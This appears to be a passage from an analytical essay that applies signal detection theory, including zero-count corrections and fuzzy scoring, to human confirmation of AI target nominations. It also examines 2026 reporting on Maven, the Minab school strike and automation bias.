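If operators in a war confirm 20% or 50% of false nominations after a perfect trial, luck in the sample cannot explain the gap. The war must differ from the trial in ways that no confidence limit covers. The operators may have less time, worse images or more civilian objects that resemble targets, or they may have been unusually careful in the trial because they knew someone was scoring them.

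### Zero counts and d'

The formula for sensitivity also fails when an operator confirms none of the false nominations, because the z-score of a proportion of 0 is minus infinity and d' becomes infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of confirmations and 1 to the number of nominations, which turns 0 out of 60 into 0.5 out of 61, or 0.8%. Another correction replaces only the zero, giving 0.5 out of 60, which is nearly the same.

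With a confirmation rate of 80% for correct nominations, the repaired d' is 3.2, but the repair depends on the size of the trial. Operators who confirmed none of 20 false nominations would get a d' of 2.8, and operators who confirmed none of 600 would get 4.0. Two weapons whose operators confirmed no false nominations can therefore seem to differ in sensitivity only because one was tested for longer.

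The adjusted rate of 0.8% would also imply less than one wrongful engagement per area, compared with about five at the upper limit. The adjustment, which counts half a confirmation, is a convention for keeping the arithmetic finite. An evaluator who wants to know how bad the weapon might be should use the upper limit, which lowers d' to 2.5.

### Checking the models' assumptions

Predictions about other thresholds depend on the shape of the evidence distributions, but the counts above don't. Engineers can check the equal-spread assumption for the classifier by plotting z(H) against z(F) at many thresholds. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The evaluator can ask the operator for confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, because each step on the rating scale supplies another point.

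Unequal spread in the scores can change whether the pair outperforms a stricter classifier. With equal spread, the classifier alone finds 35 targets at a threshold where it engages 19 civilian objects, and the pair with independent errors finds 36. Civilian objects could easily be more varied than military ones. If the spread of target scores is 0.7 times that of civilian scores, a classifier with the same original hit and false alarm rates finds 29 targets at the stricter threshold, fewer than the pair, but if the spread is 1.5 times as large, it finds 39, more than the pair.

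The confidence limit also assumes that the 60 decisions are independent. Suppose the trial used three operators, each judging 20 false nominations, and that a quarter of all operators confirm half of the false nominations they see, while the rest confirm none. The average confirmation rate is then 12.5%, which means about 12 wrongful engagements in the area. Yet because the trial samples only three operators, there is a 42% chance (0.75 cubed) that it includes none of the careless ones and ends with no confirmations.

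Scenes cause the same problem. Sixty false nominations from two farms are much weaker evidence than sixty from sixty places, because whatever makes one barn look like a launcher shed probably affects the other barns on the same farm. An evaluator can allow for this by recruiting many operators, sampling many scenes, and calculating the limit from the variation between operators and between scenes.

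The third assumption is that the base rate stays stable. When 50 of 1,000 objects are targets, a pair at the trial's upper limit engages about 5 civilian objects and 36 targets. If only 10 of the 1,000 are targets, it engages about 5 civilian objects and 7 targets, and the civilian share of engagements rises from 11% to 40%. The base rate is likely to fall during a campaign, as the attacker destroys the obvious targets and the defender hides others.

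Dougherty's panel assumed a high base rate late in the process. It reasoned that once people have chosen a target, the weapon searches such a small area that false alarms are unlikely, so its recognition software can use a lenient threshold. This reasoning depends on the earlier choice being right. If people chose the wrong building, reliable recognition makes a strike on it more likely.

### Objects that are only partly targets

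All of these calculations treat an object as a target or not a target. A bridge that carries both ammunition trucks and school buses doesn't fit either label comfortably. *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, which Parasuraman and colleagues developed, gives each event a value s between 0 and 1 for how far it is a signal, and each response a value r for how strongly the detector answered "yes". Each event then counts partly towards several outcomes:

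hit = min(s, r)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

false alarm = max(r − s, 0)

correct rejection = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

The four values always add up to 1. The hit rate is the sum of the hit values divided by the sum of s over all events. The false alarm rate is the sum of the false alarm values divided by the sum of 1 − s. If every s and r is 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to the ordinary ones.

In their air traffic example, Parasuraman and colleagues set s at 1 for a collision, 0.9 for two aircraft at the legal minimum distance of five nautical miles, and 0.5 for two aircraft at ten. Someone has to choose a similar scale for military objects. Suppose the area has 50 plain targets, 930 plain civilian objects and 20 mixed objects that each have an s of 0.4. The pair engages 36 of the plain targets, 5 of the plain civilian objects and 10 of the mixed objects.

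| How the analyst counts the mixed objects | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All as targets | 66% | 0.5% | 10% |
| All as civilian | 72% | 1.6% | 29% |
| Each as 0.4 of a target | 69% | 1.2% | 22% |

With yes-or-no labels, the analyst's decision about 20 objects triples the false alarm rate. The fuzzy version expresses that decision as a value of s, but the result still depends on it, because changing s from 0.4 to 0.8 would lower the wrong share again. Parasuraman and colleagues accept that such scales can be subjective. A careful evaluator would publish the results for several values of s.

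Fuzzy scoring adds most when the response also has degrees. An operator who sends a drone for another look at an object with an s of 0.4 might get an r of 0.5. The formulas score this as a hit of 0.4, a correct rejection of 0.5 and a false alarm of only 0.1. For a strike, r is 1, and the method gives the same totals as treating s as the probability that the object is a target. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but s is a degree for the bridge, which has two uses, and a probability for a truck under a tarpaulin, which has one use that the operator doesn't know.

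Fuzzy scores also average harms that people may not want to average. Ten strikes on mixed objects, such as buses, count as four hits and six false alarms regardless of how many people were on board.

### Reports from operations in 2026

Witnesses testified to the US Congress on 16 September 2026 about the pace of AI-assisted targeting. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. They told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

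The war with Iran began on 28 February. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by Palantir. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

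A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone spent checking a target, because many people work in parallel and do much of the checking before the first missile leaves. The pace makes the witnesses' worry reasonable, but it isn't evidence that operators confirmed more false nominations. An evaluator could test for this effect by giving operators the same nominations at the wartime pace and at a slower one, and comparing the confirmation rates.

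Another case from the war involved no strike. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report's author had used AI. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, US forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air before someone discovered the mistake.

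Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. He also notes that CNN's report doesn't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light, so it is unclear whether the machine misidentified the cargo, the analyst misread a correct output, or the underlying data were wrong. The episode also didn't involve a classifier's nomination in the sense used so far. Because somebody caught the error, a count of wrongful engagements would leave the episode out.

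### The school in Minab

The deadliest disputed case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that satellite images show the school inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

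Officials told reporters in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. An official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date but differ on what part AI played.

- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sources for Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who had built the target list over many years.
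- In July, CNN's sources said that the targeting platform had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises their account.
- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased inquiry, who listed overreliance on AI as one cause alongside outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays the finding under a headline that drops the other causes.
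- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The belief in the headline is that of David Petraeus, a retired US general, and is not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts may be compatible, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had entered in its database years earlier. The United States is known to have used Maven widely in the campaign, but the claim that Maven recommended this site rests on Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Advisers to the defense secretary had told staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

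If the machine did recommend the site, the case shows a kind of dependence that the laboratory experiments left out, because the recommendation and the human check would both have relied on the same outdated record. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers check targets again one or two days before a strike, but that a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this one. An operator with excellent judgment would still have confirmed the nomination, and a trial using current images would not have revealed the danger.

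Fuzzy scoring would not have helped either, because the school was a civilian object on the day of the strike and the old record was wrong. A better remedy is to check how old the evidence is. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Whether this works depends on the AI having access to newer information than the list it is checking.

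### Why incidents don't give a rate

A reported incident adds at most one to the count of false nominations that operators confirmed. Calculating the confirmation rate also requires the total number of false nominations they received, which a reported incident doesn't show.

The published totals for the Iran war don't show how often operators confirmed false nominations. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports 13,500 US strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. That total counts nominations that people approved, plus any targets that people chose themselves. Suppose a full investigation found that 10% of those strikes, or 1,350, had hit something that was not a lawful target. If the operators had received 1,500 false nominations, they confirmed 90% of them. If they had received 27,000, they confirmed 5%. Either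 way, 10% of the strikes would be wrong, although the confirmation step would have stopped 150 false nominations in the first case and 25,650 in the second.

Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that even the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided in the earlier war in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

The meaning of an error rate for a machine alone also depends on what it is a percentage of. Keating cites a report by +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, although it made errors as much as 10% of the time. If 10% of the people it named were not Hamas members and soldiers approved every name, 10% of the approvals were wrong. If instead it wrongly named 10% of all the civilians it examined, the share of wrong approvals could be far higher, and would be 68% with the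 example classifier's hit rate and base rate.

Even a single case can be hard to classify. Shabibi describes a US attack in Syria in 2019 on a vehicle that Maven had detected and the human observers had missed. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, and the results of a second review never came out. An evaluator who relied on the military's judgment would count Maven's detection as a correct nomination, and one who believed the survivor would count it as false.

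A military could estimate the rates from its own operations if it recorded every nomination and had independent investigators establish what the objects in a random sample of nominations had been. The sample has to include rejected nominations, because investigators usually examine bombed sites and would otherwise miss false nominations that operators correctly rejected.
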